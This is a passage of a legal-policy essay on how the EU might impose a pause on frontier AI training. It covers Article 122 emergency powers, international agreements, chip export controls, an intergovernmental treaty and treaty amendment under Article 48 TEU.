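The Council's lawyers say that measures under Article 122(1) must be temporary and may not circumvent the articles meant for normal times. Most of the 2022 energy measures were set to last about a year or less, though the Council extended several. The ban on moving Russian assets has no fixed end and depends on conditions that could persist for years, so the court's ruling on it will also show how loosely the Council may interpret "temporary".

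Merijn Chamon, in a 2023 study for Parliament, took a less strict view of duration, noting that the Council had adopted two permanent frameworks under Article 122(1), one for emergency support inside the EU and one for medical supplies during a health crisis. Mańko reconciles these frameworks with the lawyers' view by noting that they address temporary situations. The Council could try the same with AI by adopting a permanent procedure for suspending dangerous training after an attack for, say, six months at a time. This would resemble the stop power discussed above, except that Parliament would have had no vote on it.

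Parliament would very likely object to the use of Article 122. Since 2024 its rules have provided for inviting the Commission to explain any planned use of the article, and its legal affairs committee checks whether it is the right legal basis. That committee backed the legal action against SAFE. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the case as Parliament's challenge to a habit of using Article 122 that began in the pandemic and grew during the energy crisis.

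Article 122 would work best as a stopgap. The Council could suspend training for six months while it and Parliament worked on an ordinary law. Opponents would question a much longer suspension, since the 2026 amendments to the AI Act took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

A sales ban could then continue under Article 114. A training-only ban would probably have to continue under Article 352, where a single government could veto it. Mańko's briefing mentions older case law under which the emergency clause should later give way to another suitable article. If no other article allowed the ban to be adopted by majority, the Council could not renew its emergency measure indefinitely instead.

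### The new interest in an international agreement

In a non-binding resolution in November 2026, Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global effects on security and society, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and with the EU in a leading role. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times. Most of it concerns AI in elections, public administration and Parliament's own work. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* reports that Parliament also asked for safeguards that do not hold back innovation or competitiveness. Members who voted for the resolution were therefore not voting to stop training.

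Some members had gone further in the debate of 22 October. As Soares reports, Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China, building on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Axel Voss wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), along with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. The Commission's speaker, Jozef Síkela, talked more modestly about working through existing forums on evaluating models and verifying claims about them.

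The Commission has since renewed its efforts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes for an agreement now that the Democrats have won both chambers of the US Congress. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen warned that working with Congress would take time. Congress cannot deliver a treaty alone, because the president has to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. The Commission is not known to have asked the Council for permission to negotiate a limit on training.

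### How the EU joins an agreement

Article 216 TFEU lets the EU conclude an international agreement when the treaties or an EU law provide for it, when the agreement is necessary to achieve a treaty objective within the EU's policies, or when it is likely to affect common EU rules or alter their scope. These agreements bind the EU institutions and the member states.

Article 218 sets out the procedure for international agreements. The Commission asks to open talks, except on matters of foreign policy. The Council authorises the talks, can give the negotiators instructions, and later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field where it legislates jointly with the Council. The Council normally acts by qualified majority, but it must act unanimously if an internal EU law on the same subject would require unanimity. A ban that requires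 Article 352 would therefore still need unanimity if the EU negotiated it with the United States.

The closest precedent on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. In August 2024, the Council of the EU decided to sign it on the basis of Article 114, together with Article 218, which sets the procedure for signing. It could use Article 114 because the AI Act had already laid down common rules on much of what the convention covers. The EU intends to carry out its obligations mainly through the Act, so it did not need a new power over training to sign the convention.

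### Would a pause treaty give the EU a new power?

An international agreement would not give the EU a new power to impose a moratorium. Article 216 TFEU allows agreements that are necessary to achieve a treaty objective, and supporters could argue that a pause in training was necessary to protect the internal market. But the principle of conferral, which limits the EU to the powers the treaties give it, also applies to international agreements. The Court refused on that ground to let the Community join the European Convention on Human Rights in 1996. Even if the EU did conclude a pause treaty, it would still need a legal basis for a law requiring developers to stop training.

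The member states are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Parliament's chosen model, but the EU is not. In 1973 the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) agreed with the IAEA on inspections in those of its member states that had no nuclear weapons. Euratom could do this because its founding treaty had already given it inspectors and powers over nuclear material. The EU has no comparable power over training runs.

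A pause treaty would therefore probably be a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states join together. The EU would take on the obligations about selling models, and the member states would take on those about training and military use. Each state would have to ratify its part under its own constitution. In practice the EU usually waits for every state to ratify before it concludes such an agreement, so a reluctant government could still cause a long delay.

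Restricting chip exports would be easier. Trade policy is an exclusive EU power under Article 207 TFEU, and the EU already uses it to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU could probably agree by majority to stop exports of advanced chips to countries that refused to join the pause, but this would not affect chips already in the EU, such as those near Lyon.

A treaty could, however, strengthen the case for a training ban under Article 114. The tobacco convention helped to show that national laws on menthol would diverge, and national laws implementing a pause treaty might diverge in ways that affect competition more. Suppose Denmark banned its companies from training frontier models anywhere in the world, while France banned training only on French territory. A French company could then train on rented chips in a country outside the treaty, but a Danish company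 could not. A common EU rule would remove that difference, which would give a training-only ban a much stronger internal market justification than it has now.

If the United States had joined the treaty, the law in Texas would also stop Redmesa. Opponents of the European ban could no longer say that it merely handed business to American developers, and the ban would be part of a wider measure with a real chance of reducing the danger. A treaty limited to European countries would have neither effect.

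Before an international agreement takes effect for the EU, a member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the treaties, including whether the EU has the power to conclude it. If the Court finds that it is not compatible, the agreement cannot take effect unless it or the treaties are changed.

The Court of Justice's review of draft agreements is a serious obstacle. In 2014 the Court rejected a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and it scheduled a hearing on a revised draft for 7 and 8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler, 2026) argues that the Court should reject the revised draft too, because accession would let the European Court of Human Rights review EU foreign-policy acts that the Court of Justice cannot. A pause treaty might cause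 a related problem if it let an international inspection agency give binding interpretations of EU law. But an early ruling would have one advantage for a moratorium, because governments would learn whether the legal basis was sound before any developer had to stop training.

Willing governments could also make a treaty among themselves, outside EU law. In March 2012, 25 of the then 27 member states signed the Fiscal Compact on budget discipline after the United Kingdom refused to support a change to the EU treaties. It came into force ten months later, once 12 eurozone countries had ratified it. A training pause agreed this way would use the states' own powers, so conferral would not prevent it. The pause would still have to respect the AI Act, which probably allows national rules on training but not on sales. However, Aubrac could move its training run to a member state that had not joined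 the treaty.

### Amending the treaties

A treaty amendment could explicitly give the EU the power it lacks. Under the ordinary procedure in Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, any member state, the European Parliament or the Commission may propose one. Proposals may increase or reduce the EU's powers. The heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, decide by simple majority whether to examine the proposal.

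The usual next step is a convention of representatives from national parliaments, governments, the European Parliament and the Commission, which makes a recommendation by consensus. The European Council can skip the convention for a limited change if the European Parliament consents. A conference of the governments must then agree on the text unanimously, and all 27 states must ratify it, some perhaps by referendum.

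Article 48(6) TEU contains a simpler procedure for amending Part Three of the TFEU, which includes Article 114. It requires a unanimous decision of the European Council and approval by every member state, without a convention or conference. But an amendment made this way "shall not increase the competences conferred on the Union". In *Pringle* (2012), the Court upheld an amendment that let eurozone countries create a rescue fund, because it gave the EU no new power.

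Giving the EU the power to forbid training would almost certainly increase its competences. If supporters described the amendment as merely clarifying Article 114, they would have to claim that the article already allows a training ban, in which case they would not need the amendment.

Governments also cannot avoid a veto under Article 352 by using the simplified procedure in Article 48(7) to switch from unanimity to majority voting, because Article 353 TFEU expressly excludes Article 352 from that procedure.

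The Lisbon Treaty shows how long an amendment can take. Governments signed it on 13 December 2007. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008 and approved it in a second referendum in October 2009, and it entered into force on 1 December 2009, 719 days after signature. Aubrac could have completed 20 consecutive 35-day runs in that time. The 719 days understate the delay, because the negotiators reused much of a constitutional treaty that French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005.

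Negotiations on a short AI amendment would probably widen to other subjects, though they might move faster if they did not. Parliament's November resolution already proposes adding rights to the Charter, including protection of a person's identity and likeness, and governments want changes of their own. If 22 states had ratified an amendment two years after signature and the others had difficulty ratifying it, the European Council would discuss the problem, but it could not bring the amendment into force without them.

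The new power could fit into one sentence:

> The European Parliament and the Council, acting in accordance with the ordinary legislative procedure, may prohibit, limit or suspend the training, further development and use of artificial intelligence models where necessary to prevent a serious risk to public safety in more than one Member State, whether or not the models are intended for the market.

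Because of the reference to public safety, the legislature would not have to find obstacles to trade. The last clause would cover a model that Aubrac trained only to help design its successor. The word "suspend" would allow a stop power, although the law creating it would still need to set clear conditions. Drafters would also have to state that the EU may use this power even when it limits a national research programme, or opponents would cite Article 4(3) TFEU, which protects such programmes.

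Parliament and the Council would then still have to pass the moratorium itself. It would not cover the training of AI for military use unless governments also changed the treaty clause that reserves national security to the member states, and France would be unlikely to ratify that change.
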